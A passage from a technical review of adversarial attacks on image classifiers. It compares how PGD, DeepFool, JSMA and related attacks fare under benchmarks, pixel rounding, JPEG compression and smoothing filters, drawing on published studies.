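| L∞ | Auto-PGD, difference of logits ratio | 17 | 0.24 |
| L∞ | basic iterative method | 40 | 0.28 |
| L∞ | PGD | 49 | 0.29 |

Replacing JSMA's saliency map with DeepFool's, or removing it altogether, almost always improved the attack. That fits a weakness in JSMA's score, which does not consider which rival class ranks highest. PGD differs from the basic iterative method here only in its random start, which brought no benefit on this network. A random start was a serious mistake in L0 attacks because it changes most of the pixels before the search begins.

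DeepFool's low rank is an artefact of the 1 per cent threshold. Accuracy under DeepFool dropped sharply at a tiny perturbation budget, but a few images kept their labels, and the ranking counts that as failure. Sheatsley and colleagues call DeepFool clearly superior based on its accuracy curve and say its rank puzzled them. Those images may have kept their labels because the researchers' formula for DeepFool's step omits the final 2 per cent overshoot, which could leave some images on the decision boundary.

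They therefore propose a measure that uses the whole curve. For each budget, they take the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks produces, and they call this hypothetical best attack the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They then score each real attack by the area between its curve and this one. The budget can also include computing time, added to the perturbation's size with a weight from 0 to 2, and an attack that needs the derivatives of every class can then lose its advantage.

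No attack was best at every budget. The study covers seven datasets, including images and records of phishing websites, network traffic and malware. The ranking of the attacks changed with the dataset, the norm and whether the network had adversarial training, so the MNIST ranks above are a poor guide to how the attacks would rank on photographs.

### Smallness within a fixed allowance

Cinà and colleagues use a similar area in AttackBench, but on larger networks and with existing code. They tested 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, then dropped some of the weaker implementations and tested the rest on four ImageNet networks. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. An attack scores 100 if it matches that minimum on every image, and 0 if it finds no successful perturbation up to the size of the largest minimum.

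Suppose a network correctly labels two images, and the smallest known changes that flip them have sizes 1 and 2. An attack that needs changes of sizes 1.5 and 2 scores 50, because it closes half the area that the best results close. A score of 50 therefore does not mean the changes are twice as large as necessary.

To include PGD and other fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each one at ten values of ε to find the smallest that worked. They doubled or halved ε at first, then narrowed the interval. The scores below are averages over the five CIFAR-10 networks. A range shows the spread between libraries.

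| Attack | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Direction and Norm | 92.9 | – |
| Auto-PGD | 92.9 | 97.5 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 92.2 | 97.6 |
| PGD | 55–83 | 88–93 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6 | 46.8 |

DeepFool is designed to find small perturbations, but it is among the five lowest-scoring attacks for both norms. This is partly because it stops at the first wrong label, while the leading attacks keep improving until their allowance runs out. On the undefended network it scored 67 in both norms, a respectable score for so little computation.

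DeepFool's worst result came on Xiao and colleagues' network, which masks its gradients. Foolbox's L2 version changed the label of every image there but scored only 0.9 because the perturbations were very large. PGD scored between 67 and 80 on the same network. When gradients are misleading, DeepFool can step much too far, and it never shortens the perturbation afterwards. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks, like PGD, use a step length that doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and that most also shorten their steps as they go.

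Among the L0 attacks, σ-zero scored highest, with 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet. JSMA is listed among the attacks but has no score. The newer Sparse-PGD clearly beat σ-zero in the 2026 comparison in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

### What makes an attack strong

Researchers call an attack strong if it changes most labels within a set limit on the size of the change, if it needs only a small change, if it makes the network confident in the wrong label, or if the error remains after the image is processed. These qualities can conflict. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, DeepFool succeeded every time when there was no limit on the size of the change, but its score for keeping the change small was almost the worst possible.

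Confidence conflicts with smallness even when nothing goes wrong. On the four-pixel row, with PGD limited to two grey levels and JSMA lowering one pixel at a time, the attacks end as follows:

| Attack | Pixels changed | L2 size in grey levels | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4 | 4 | 52.0% |
| DeepFool | 4 | 0.55 | 50.01% |
| NewtonFool | 4 | 0.54 | 50.00% |
| JSMA | 1 | 128 | 95.2% |

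JSMA changes the fewest pixels and produces the most confident misclassification, but its perturbation is by far the largest in L2 norm. NewtonFool has the smallest L2 perturbation, and it leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that the top two classes get almost equal scores.

PGD's high scores in AttackBench depend on searching for the smallest ε that works. A single run at ε = 8/255 may push images much further past the decision boundary, and those images would score badly on perturbation size.

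AttackBench's results hint at how much rounding lowers an attack's score, though it does not rank attacks by whether their images survive processing. It tests two forms of one library's Decoupled Direction and Norm attack. The standard form rounds its images to 256 levels, so the other form's label, "NQ", seems to mean "no quantisation". On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the standard form scored 93.3 and the NQ form 98.0. On one of the adversarially trained networks, they scored 82.4 and 98.0.

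## What rounding to whole pixel values does to each attack

Saving an attacked image as an ordinary file rounds each pixel to the nearest whole grey level. If the attack changed a pixel by less than half a level, the pixel rounds back to its original level and the change disappears. A larger change survives, though rounding may increase or decrease it by up to half a level. The label stays wrong if the surviving changes keep the image past the decision boundary.

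### The half-level threshold

In the four-pixel row every pixel starts at 128. The table gives each attack's changes in grey levels.

| Attack | Change | Change after rounding | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit of 2 | −2, −2, +2, −2 | the same | −0.079 | −0.079 |
| PGD, L2 limit of 4 | −1.70, −3.39, +1.13, −0.57 | −2, −3, +1, −1 | −0.096 | −0.091 |
| DeepFool, L2 | −0.23, −0.47, +0.16, −0.08 | none | −0.0003 | 0.015 |
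| NewtonFool | −0.23, −0.46, +0.15, −0.08 | none | about 0 | 0.015 |
| DeepFool, L1 | 0, −0.65, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0 | −0.0003 | −0.009 |
| JSMA, lowering one pixel | 0, −128, 0, 0 | the same | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Rounding turns the DeepFool and NewtonFool images back into the original image, because no pixel moved by as much as half a level. JSMA and the L∞ version of PGD both made whole-number changes, which rounding doesn't alter. The L2 version of PGD produced fractional pixel values, so rounding weakened it slightly, but its image was far enough past the decision boundary to stay misclassified.

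The L1 version of DeepFool stops as close to the boundary as the L2 version does, but rounding strengthens its perturbation. It changes only one pixel, by more than half a level, and rounding increases that change to a full level. An adversarial image just past the boundary can therefore survive rounding if the attack concentrates its change on a few pixels.

On photographs, the L2 version of DeepFool changes pixel values very little on average, by about 0.24 grey levels on GoogLeNet for an image with a root mean square of 0.5. The PGD attacks that Tang and colleagues ran on ImageNet had limits of ε = 0.01 and 0.05, or 2.55 and 12.75 levels. Rounding increases a change at these limits to 3 or 13 levels, slightly more than allowed. These figures are only illustrative because they come from different networks and DeepFool's change varies from pixel to pixel.

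The same calculation gives larger changes for small images. If the root mean square pixel value is a third of the maximum for MNIST, which is mostly black, and half for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's published averages correspond to changes of 9 to 17 grey levels per value on MNIST and 3 to 4 on CIFAR-10. Rounding to 256 levels should have little effect on these images. Larger photographs have many more values, so each one needs to change less to lower the margin.

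### How much of the perturbation survives

Zhang and colleagues model what rounding does to the L2 size of a perturbation. If the changes are much larger than a grey level, each rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, where Δ is 1/255, and does not depend on the change itself. The mean square of such an error is Δ²/12. For a perturbation of length ρ on an image with n values, the expected squared length after rounding is

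E(D²) = ρ² + nΔ²/12

so rounding makes the perturbation longer. For the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image, the rounding errors alone have a length of about 0.59.

This formula fails for small perturbations, because the rounding error then mostly cancels the change. In that case, Zhang and colleagues assume the perturbation points in a random direction and calculate how likely each value is to move by more than half a level. Their model gives the following results for an Inception v3 image. The last column shows how much of the perturbation's effect on the margin survives rounding, also assuming that the margin is linear and the perturbation runs along its gradient.

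| L2 size before | Typical change, grey levels | Values still changed | L2 size after | Effect on the margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.07% | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% | 0.42 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 31% | 1.14 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 84% | 5.03 | 100% |

DeepFool overshoots the boundary by 2 per cent of its perturbation, so it fails if rounding removes more than about 2 per cent of its effect. In this model it survives if the typical change is about half a level or more. In the GoogLeNet illustration the typical change is 0.24 levels, so the attack keeps about two fifths of its effect and the label reverts. Raising the overshoot from 2 per cent to about a third would prevent this. Real gradients may have a few very large entries and many tiny ones, in which case more of a small perturbation would survive than the model predicts.

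Zhang and colleagues also measured attacks on ImageNet photographs with and without rounding. Using 100 steps, the L2 version of PGD changed the label of 61 per cent of images within an L2 size of 1 without rounding, but none with it. The attack could still succeed with larger perturbations, and their mean size rose from 1.11 to 1.85. The basic iterative method already needed much larger perturbations, and their mean size rose from 4.47 to 4.90. The comparison is imperfect because the L2 attack's overall success rose from 95 to 100 per cent with rounding, and rounding is unlikely to have caused that increase. On MNIST, rounding made almost no difference to any attack.

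### Success before and after saving

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 published attack tools by rounding their finished images and running the classifier again. Fourteen tools lost some of their success, and eight of them lost more than half. They also found many questions on GitHub from users asking why their adversarial examples stopped working once saved.

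For the ImageNet tests, Bu and colleagues picked 100 classes at random and took one photograph from each, using only photographs that four standard networks labelled correctly. They ran each tool's official code with its default settings. Five of the results bear on the attacks compared here:

| Attack | Network | Success before rounding | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
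| JSMA | VGG19 | 96% | 96% |
| Szegedy group's method | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |

Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair because the tools attacked different networks. They also ran targeted attacks where the tool allowed it, but DeepFool is untargeted. With 100 images, the difference between 23 and 10 per cent is weak evidence that DeepFool survives rounding better than Carlini and Wagner's attack. The difference between either of them and the basic iterative method is too large to be chance, and it matches the arithmetic.

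Bu and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in another test, which used Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method. After the attack finished, this version by default searched along the line between the original and the attacked image for the point where the label changes, and returned an image close to that point. With the same settings as before, the share of successes that rounding undid rose from 0 to 90 per cent. The momentum version of the attack gave the same result. The code came from a different library, but the added search is the obvious explanation. On the four-pixel row, the same search would shrink PGD's changes from 2 levels to about a third of a level, which rounding removes. A fixed-budget attack can therefore lose its resistance to rounding if a final step shrinks its perturbation.

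Bu and colleagues list white-box PGD among the methods that rounding affects in theory, because its random start puts pixels at fractional values, but they did not test it. Rounding may not correct the label, since a pixel that has moved by several levels keeps most of its change. They did test a black-box attack that runs PGD on estimated gradients, and its success fell from 100 to 53 per cent. That attack also adapts its step size as it runs, and turning this off improved the result, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary PGD.

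A direct measurement of PGD comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, who sampled 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked three networks. They compared rounding to the nearest level with truncation, which drops the fraction. These are the shares of attacked images that the networks still mislabelled:

| Network | PGD, rounded | Basic iterative method, rounded | Carlini and Wagner, rounded | Carlini and Wagner, truncated |
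|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 96.1% | 86.2% | 24.6% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 87.8% | 27.2% | 79.0% |
| VGG16 | 95.5% | 90.8% | 33.7% | 75.3% |

PGD survives rounding almost intact, as Tang and colleagues predicted. The basic iterative method does worse here than in the earlier study, probably because of its settings. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by exactly one grey level per step, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 grey levels. Rounding off fractions should not by itself undo the misclassification if the attack uses its whole budget, so some runs may also have stopped soon after the label changed.

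Attacks survive truncation much better than rounding because truncation always moves pixels down, as in the four-pixel row. It discards small increases but enlarges small decreases to a full level, which is usually more than enough to keep the label wrong. A tester who truncates instead of rounding will greatly overestimate how well minimum-change attacks survive storage, unless the test also measures how much the perturbation has grown.

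Rounding can make minimum-change attacks fail on some images in smaller datasets too. On CIFAR-100, 24 to 74 per cent of the Carlini and Wagner attack's images were still misclassified after rounding, depending on the network, compared with at least 98 per cent of PGD's.

### How Tang and colleagues stored their images

Tang and colleagues saved their PGD images as JPEG files and their DeepFool, Saliency Map and NewtonFool images as floating-point numbers. They justify the choice by citing the effect of quantisation on each attack, but give no figures for rounding. JPEG also discards fine detail, so only the PGD images had been through a lossy filter before smoothing.

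The choice fits the evidence for PGD and DeepFool but not for JSMA, which rounding did not weaken in the tests by Bu and colleagues. Tang and colleagues took their attacks from Foolbox and ART and don't state which θ they used, but the value should matter little. With θ = 1 there are no fractions to round, and with Foolbox's default of 0.1, rounding changes a step by only 2 per cent. On the four-pixel row, that would change the margin from −0.585 to −0.57 or −0.60, depending on the direction of rounding.

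Tang and colleagues may have stored JSMA's images as floating-point numbers only as a precaution. They did the same with images containing salt-and-pepper noise, which rounding doesn't affect because it turns scattered pixels black or white. They may also have wanted to avoid JPEG compression, which can weaken isolated dots. A lossless format with whole pixel values, such as PNG, would have preserved both kinds of image.

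The effect of rounding on NewtonFool is harder to predict, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of it. For a photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, a step of the maximum length averages about 1.3 grey levels per value, and rounding would leave nearly all of its effect. If the network's output changes steeply, NewtonFool takes shorter steps, and its changes could fall below half a level, where rounding would erase them. A version that continues after the first wrong label can end much further past the decision boundary on ImageNet, which makes rounding errors less likely to undo the attack.

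### Attacks that take rounding into account

The easiest way to prevent rounding from undoing an attack is to choose settings that keep every pixel at a whole level. The basic iterative method uses a step of one level and a whole-number limit, and JSMA uses θ = 1. When Bu and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, its default ε of 0.3 was 76.5 grey levels, and rounding undid 0.03 per cent of its successes, but none when ε was 76/255.

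Attacks that compute their own step lengths have no such setting. Bu and colleagues tried enlarging DeepFool's perturbation, but the attack did not succeed more often after rounding. A large enough overshoot ought to work, so they may not have enlarged the perturbation enough. Raising the confidence setting did help Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it also made the perturbation larger.

An attacker can also choose whether to round each pixel up or down. In DeepFool's version of the four-pixel row, every pixel lies between two whole levels, so rounding can produce 16 different images. The classifier mislabels eleven of them, but rounding to the nearest level produces one of the five it labels correctly. The smallest successful change lowers only the second pixel, by one level.

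Carlini and Wagner search for such an image greedily. If rounding restores the correct label, they change one pixel value at a time, by whole levels, until the attack works again. Bu and colleagues ran this version on MNIST and found that it greatly improved success after rounding without increasing the perturbation, but it needs many gradients. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as an optimisation problem. Each value may take one of a few whole levels on either side of the attacked value, and the attacker looks for the least detectable combination that keeps the label wrong. Even with two options per value, an image with n values has 2ⁿ combinations.

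Zhu and colleagues use a quicker rule. They compute the gradient of the loss at the finished image, then round each fractional value up if raising it increases the loss and down if lowering it does. On ImageNet this raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 25–34 per cent with ordinary rounding to 93–97 per cent, and that of PGD to at least 99 per cent. If the attack still fails, a further step averages gradients along a path between the image and a copy shifted by one grey level to estimate which pixels matter most. It raises the top-ranked fifth of the values by one level, then repeats the estimate and lowers a fifth. This brought the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack to 95–98 per cent.

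The gradient rule makes the perturbation larger. On the four-pixel row, it turns DeepFool's changes into (−1, −1, +1, −1), which brings the margin to −0.032 but raises the L2 size from 0.55 to 2. If every value of an Inception v3 image moved by one level, the perturbation would have an L2 size of 2.03. Without rounding, the best attack in the tests by Zhang and colleagues needed an L2 size of 0.16.

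Rounding at every step avoids much of this cost, because the later steps can correct the damage. The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack does this, and so does Zhang and colleagues' boundary projection. Boundary projection also adjusts its steps in anticipation. Near the boundary, rounding could erase a short step completely and waste the gradient that produced it, so the attack lengthens any step shorter than 0.1 when the image still has its true label. When the label is wrong, it looks for the step that will have the intended total size after rounding. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of rounding on ImageNet, all of which fooled the network on every image:

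| When boundary projection rounds | Mean L2 size, 20 gradients | Mean L2 size, 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adjusted lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

An attack designed to find a small perturbation can therefore produce images that still fool the classifier after 8-bit storage. Using whole pixel values makes the perturbation larger, 0.28 instead of 0.16 in this case, but it is still far smaller than PGD's.

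Bu and colleagues propose an attack that keeps every pixel at a whole value. It tries random whole-number perturbations, scores them by the classifier's probabilities, and narrows its search range around those that score well. It needs no gradients and changed the label of nearly every image in their tests on MNIST and ImageNet.

### Rounding to fewer levels

A defender can round more coarsely, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes. With 16 allowed values, spaced 17 grey levels apart, rounding removes every change below 8.5 only if each pixel starts on an allowed value, and the pixels of a photograph can start anywhere between them. A pixel at 8 rounds to 0 and a pixel at 9 rounds to 17, so an attacker who raises a pixel from 8 to 9 changes its rounded value by 17.

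If pixel values are evenly spread and rounded to levels 17 apart, raising them all by one before rounding pushes about one pixel in 17 across a threshold. Each of those pixels jumps by 17, so the average change is still one. Coarse rounding thus turns a slight change to many pixels into a large change to a few, and a linear classifier's margin falls by about as much on average as it would without rounding. The jumps add noise, which may restore the correct label if the attacked image lies close to the decision boundary, but rounding noise can also cause an unattacked image to be misclassified.

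The four-pixel row is an extreme case because each pixel starts at 128, just above the 127.5 threshold for rounding to black or white. Rounding turns the original row white and gives it a margin of about 4. PGD lowers three of the pixels to 126, so rounding turns them black and moves the margin from −0.079 to about −6. DeepFool's lowest pixel is at 127.53, so rounding turns its whole row white, like the original.

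Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, describe the same effect in terms of bits. A small change can carry over into the high-order bits, depending on the pixel's value. Going from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits. They use coarse images to train the network rather than to filter its input, and reward it for giving similar logits to the coarse and full versions of each image. They add random noise before rounding so that a pixel near a threshold can fall on either side.

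*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) measured how well coarse rounding protects a network from an attacker who knows about the rounding and accounts for it when computing the attack. The table covers networks without adversarial training. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, then accuracy under attack.

| Images | L∞ limit, grey levels | 256 levels | 8 levels | 2 levels |
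|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 99.2% / 0% | – | 98.8% / 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 25.5 | 91.2% / 0% | – | 77.2% / 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95.0% / 4.2% | 83.7% / 9.1% | 38.3% / 18.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 8 | 97.4% / 7.8% | 95.1% / 18.3% | 61.9% / 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 94.5% / 27.5% | 88.1% / 30.8% | 50.8% / 24.4% |

Rounding to two values works on MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 76.5 grey levels cannot push a black pixel past the threshold at 127.5. On the other datasets, many pixels lie near a threshold, and rounding coarse enough to stop the attack also removes much of the information needed for classification. The ImageNet accuracies under attack are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues attacked that network with a single step of one grey level.

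Retraining a network on rounded images recovers some accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with two levels, it raised accuracy to 80.4 per cent on ordinary images and 46.4 per cent under attack. The accuracy under attack is a large gain over 4.2 per cent, but the defence still lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 points and protects only against changes of up to two grey levels. Rounding added little to a network that already had adversarial training. For the existing CIFAR-10 network, the best setting raised accuracy from 45.5 to 47.2 per cent against attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 grey levels.

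Evenly spaced levels can merge classes that are easy to tell apart. If images had a single pixel, near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other, rounding to 0 or 1 would turn both into 1. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues then chose a set of colours from the training images, favouring the most common and keeping them a minimum distance apart, and replaced each pixel with the nearest colour. With 300 colours, the ImageNet network without adversarial training kept 34.8 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 27.5 per cent without rounding.

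Chen and colleagues trace the failure of rounding on complex images to two conflicting requirements. The rounding levels must be far enough apart that a small change cannot move a pixel from one to the next, but every pixel must also lie close to a level so that rounding loses little information. They prove that rounding helps if pixel values form well-separated clusters and the network already tolerates small changes. The colours in photographs do not form such clusters, but on MNIST they could certify a minimum accuracy against every attack within the perturbation limit.

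Even on MNIST, the protection from rounding depends on limiting the size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an attack that took the rounding into account and had no fixed limit on perturbation size. With pixels rounded to two levels, the attack found an adversarial example for every digit, but the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 1.38 to 3.86.

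## What smoothing does to each attack

Whether a change survives rounding depends on its size at each pixel, while the effect of a smoothing filter depends on how the change varies between neighboring pixels, so an attack can survive one and not the other.

### Averages and medians

A mean filter of width 3 averages each pixel with its two neighbours. The filter is linear, so smoothing an attacked image gives the smoothed original plus the smoothed perturbation. A perturbation of −2 at every pixel passes through unchanged. If the changes alternate between −2 and +2, each average has two values of one sign and one of the other, so the perturbation shrinks to a third of its size. If the signs are random, the typical change falls to 58 per cent of its size with this filter, or to a third with a 3 × 3 mean filter. A Gaussian filter has a similar effect.

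Smoothing the image changes a linear classifier's margin exactly as smoothing its weights would. If the filter repeats the edge pixels to fill its window, the four-pixel classifier's effective weights change from (3, 6, −2, 1) to (4, 2.33, 1.67, 0). If the attacker doesn't know about the filter, PGD uses the original weights and raises the third pixel because its weight is −2, but with the filter in place, raising that pixel increases the margin.

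A median filter's output doesn't depend on how far a single outlier lies from the rest of the window. In a 3 × 3 window, an attacker has to change at least five of the nine pixels to push the median outside the range of the original values, so an isolated black or white dot can't do it.

The table shows the margin of the four-pixel row after each attack, with filters of width 3. A negative margin means the label is wrong.

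| Attack | No filter | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit of 2 | −0.079 | −0.022 | −0.048 |
| DeepFool, L2 | −0.0003 | +0.008 | +0.007 |
| NewtonFool | about 0 | +0.008 | +0.007 |
| JSMA, lowering one pixel | −3.0 | −1.16 | +0.015 |

Both filters restore the original label after DeepFool and NewtonFool, but neither does after PGD. The mean filter keeps 39 per cent of PGD's effect on the margin, which is less than the 45 per cent it keeps of DeepFool's. PGD still survives because it lowered the margin by about six times the amount needed to change the label, so a sixth of its effect is enough. DeepFool overshoots the boundary by only 2 per cent, so 98 per cent of its effect must remain. To survive the mean filter, its perturbation would have to be 2.2 times as large as the one that just reaches the boundary.

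JSMA's single black pixel easily survives the mean filter, but the median filter removes it completely. Against PGD, the median is less effective than the mean. PGD raised the third pixel by 2 and lowered the pixels on either side by 2, so the median leaves all four pixels lowered by 2. The same can happen in a flat area of a photograph where PGD has changed every pixel by +ε or −ε. The median change among any nine of those pixels is still +ε or −ε, while the mean change is usually much smaller.

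Stronger averaging doesn't restore the correct label after PGD either. If the mean filter is applied repeatedly until the row is uniform, the margin settles at −0.016. PGD lowered the row's average brightness by one level, and averaging doesn't undo that. A filter strong enough to remove broad changes from a photograph would also remove its broad shapes.

The filters don't harm the original row because its pixels are identical, but they can damage the edges and texture in a photograph. A width-3 mean turns the sharp edge 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 into 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. A median leaves that edge unchanged, but in a 3 × 3 window it erases any line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine places. It also rounds off the corners of objects. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) describes Gaussian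 blur as removing fine textures and softening edges, which loses information about shape. A network trained on sharp images may need those details to classify an image correctly.

### Filters that spare edges

A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives less weight to neighbours whose values are very different. For a pixel p with value I(p), the result is

B(p) = (1/W) · Σ G₁(distance from p to q) · G₂(|I(p) − I(q)|) · I(q)

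where the sum runs over the neighbours q, G₁ and G₂ are bell-shaped functions, and W is the total weight. Suppose G₂ has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. A neighbour 2 levels away then keeps 98 per cent of its weight, while one 50 levels away keeps almost none. The filter evens out small differences but doesn't mix pixels from opposite sides of an edge.

Anisotropic diffusion works towards the same goal in many small passes. Each pass moves every pixel part of the way towards its neighbours, and the rate of mixing falls where brightness changes steeply. One common choice for that rate is

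c = exp(−(‖∇I‖/K)²)

where ∇I here measures how fast brightness changes across the image, and K sets how steep a change must be to count as an edge. The number of passes determines the strength of the filter.

Non-local means compares the small patch around a pixel with patches elsewhere in the image and averages the pixels whose surroundings look alike.

All three filters are suited to removing many small changes, but they work poorly against JSMA. A lone white pixel differs so much from its neighbours that the filters preserve it as an edge.

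### JPEG as a filter

How much of a perturbation JPEG removes depends on the divisors it applies to the 64 wave patterns in each block. At quality 75, the divisors in the commonly used brightness table range from 5 for some coarse patterns to 61 for some fine ones.

If a perturbation changes every pixel in a block by 2 grey levels and spreads evenly over the patterns, it changes the strength of each pattern by 2. Most fine patterns in a photograph have a strength close to zero, and rounding returns them to zero unless the change exceeds half the divisor, so a change of 2 disappears from them. At PGD's limit of 12.75 grey levels, the strength of each pattern changes by about 13, which is still less than half the divisor for more than half of the patterns.

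In JPEG compression, coarse patterns have larger strengths than fine ones, and these can lie anywhere between two rounding levels. As with coarse pixel rounding, a small change pushes some of them across a threshold, so the coarse part of a perturbation survives on average. JPEG therefore acts much like a blur that also adds rounding noise.

### PGD images under seven filters

Tang and colleagues measured how well smoothing undoes PGD. They ran 20 steps of PGD on each of the 39,156 ImageNet validation photographs that ResNet-152 had labelled correctly. They then tried seven filters, adjusting the settings of each, one at a time, to get the highest accuracy on the attacked images.

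The mean filter, the bilateral filter, anisotropic diffusion and modified curvature motion did best. Modified curvature motion treats a colour image as a surface and gradually reduces its area. Median, Gaussian and non-local means filters scored 20 to 30 per cent lower. The median filter's weakness against changes of +ε and −ε may explain its lower score. Edge-preserving filters did not reliably beat the plain ones, and Tang and colleagues suggest that edge-preserving filters also preserve structure in strong noise.

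For anisotropic diffusion, the share of attacked photographs with correct labels was:

| PGD limit | In grey levels | Same strength for every image | Best strength for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 55.5% | 70.1% |

Rounding leaves PGD images almost unchanged, but diffusion restored most of them here. Tang and colleagues had also stored these photographs as JPEGs, so diffusion doesn't account for all of the recovery. The settings were also chosen using the same attacked images on which the scores were measured.

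The last column is an upper bound. Tang and colleagues ran diffusion for up to 30 passes and counted an image as restored if the label was correct after any of them, but a defender doesn't know the true label and so can't tell which pass to stop at. The column also shows that images differ in how much smoothing they need, and that about 16 per cent of the images with the smaller perturbation were not restored at any strength.

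As a filter gets stronger, accuracy on attacked images first rises because the filter removes more of the perturbation, then falls because it removes too much of the photograph. The filter strength that works best on attacked images may not be the best for unattacked ones.

Running PGD for more steps does not always lower accuracy on filtered images. Tang and colleagues fixed each filter at its best setting and varied PGD from 1 to 100 steps. Accuracy first fell, then recovered as the number of steps increased. Without a filter, it fell and stayed low. To save time, they switched at 50 steps to a subset of 5,000 images. This left a visible bump in the curves, so accuracies on either side of that point are not strictly comparable.

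They explain the recovery only with a sketch of the attack and the filter moving the image along different paths. A plausible cause is that the later steps fit the perturbation more closely to the unfiltered network. Those steps can add fine detail that the filter removes, or replace broad changes that would have passed through it. Nothing in PGD prevents either, because it never computes the loss of the filtered image. The recovery is thus a result of the static test, and doesn't mean that a long attack is weaker than a short one against an attacker's actual target.

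### How a filter can score 100 per cent

Accuracy also varied widely between classes. With diffusion as the filter, it was below 20 per cent for the worst ImageNet class and almost 100 per cent for the best. Tang and colleagues used this variation to show how easy it is to make a chosen filter look better than the others. For each filter, they collected the attacked images that it restored and kept those with the most confident labels. Each collection had more than 20,000 images.

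| Images chosen to favour | Diffusion | Mean | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 100% | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Mean | 93.6% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Bilateral | 92.8% | 93.8% | 100% |

Diffusion scored 100 per cent because the test images were chosen from the about 28,000 it had already restored. The other filters also did well on these images, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the photographs. Even with thousands of images, a lead of several points for one filter means little unless the tester explains how the images were chosen.

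### Median filters and coarse rounding, attack by attack

*Feature Squeezing* gives the clearest comparison between attacks, because Xu, Evans and Qi tested several of them against the same filters. They attacked the first 100 correctly classified images in each of three datasets. The target networks were a small network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. The attacker had full access to the network but didn't know about the filter. All the attacked images were rounded to 8 bits before filtering, so the table excludes any loss of attack success caused by storing images in the usual 8-bit format.

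The table shows accuracy on attacked images. It uses the basic iterative method in place of PGD, which is closely related. JSMA has two figures because it was run once towards the next class in numerical order and once towards the least likely class.

| Images | Filter | No attack | Basic iterative | DeepFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.4% | 9% | – | 27%, 40% |
| MNIST | 2 levels | 99.3% | 87% | – | 50%, 49% |
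| MNIST | median, 3 × 3 | 99.0% | 14% | – | 82%, 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 94.8% | 8% | 2% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 levels | 93.1% | 29% | 72% | 23%, 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | median, 2 × 2 | 89.3% | 56% | 83% | 84%, 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | non-local means | 91.2% | 46% | 76% | 44%, 32% |
| ImageNet | none | 69.7% | 0% | 11% | – |
| ImageNet | 16 levels | 68.0% | 4% | 44% | – |
| ImageNet | median, 2 × 2 | 65.4% | 28% | 72% | – |
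| ImageNet | median, 3 × 3 | 62.1% | 41% | 66% | – |
| ImageNet | non-local means | 65.4% | 25% | 57% | – |

The table has no DeepFool result for MNIST because the attack made the digits unrecognisable, and no JSMA result for ImageNet because JSMA needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available. An attacked ImageNet score can exceed the "no attack" score because the attacks used only images the network had labelled correctly, while the "no attack" column also includes images it mislabels. Each attacked score is based on only 100 images, so differences of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

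On MNIST, rounding pixels to black and white defeats the basic iterative method but only partly helps against JSMA, while a median filter defeats JSMA but only partly helps against the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, the median filter restores most of JSMA's images. Non-local means restores fewer than half, as expected, because it averages only similar patches.

The same pattern holds for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which also makes large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 median filter raised accuracy against it from 0 to at least 85 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for non-local means and at most 10 per cent for rounding to 16 levels. The median filter also reached 85 per cent on ImageNet.

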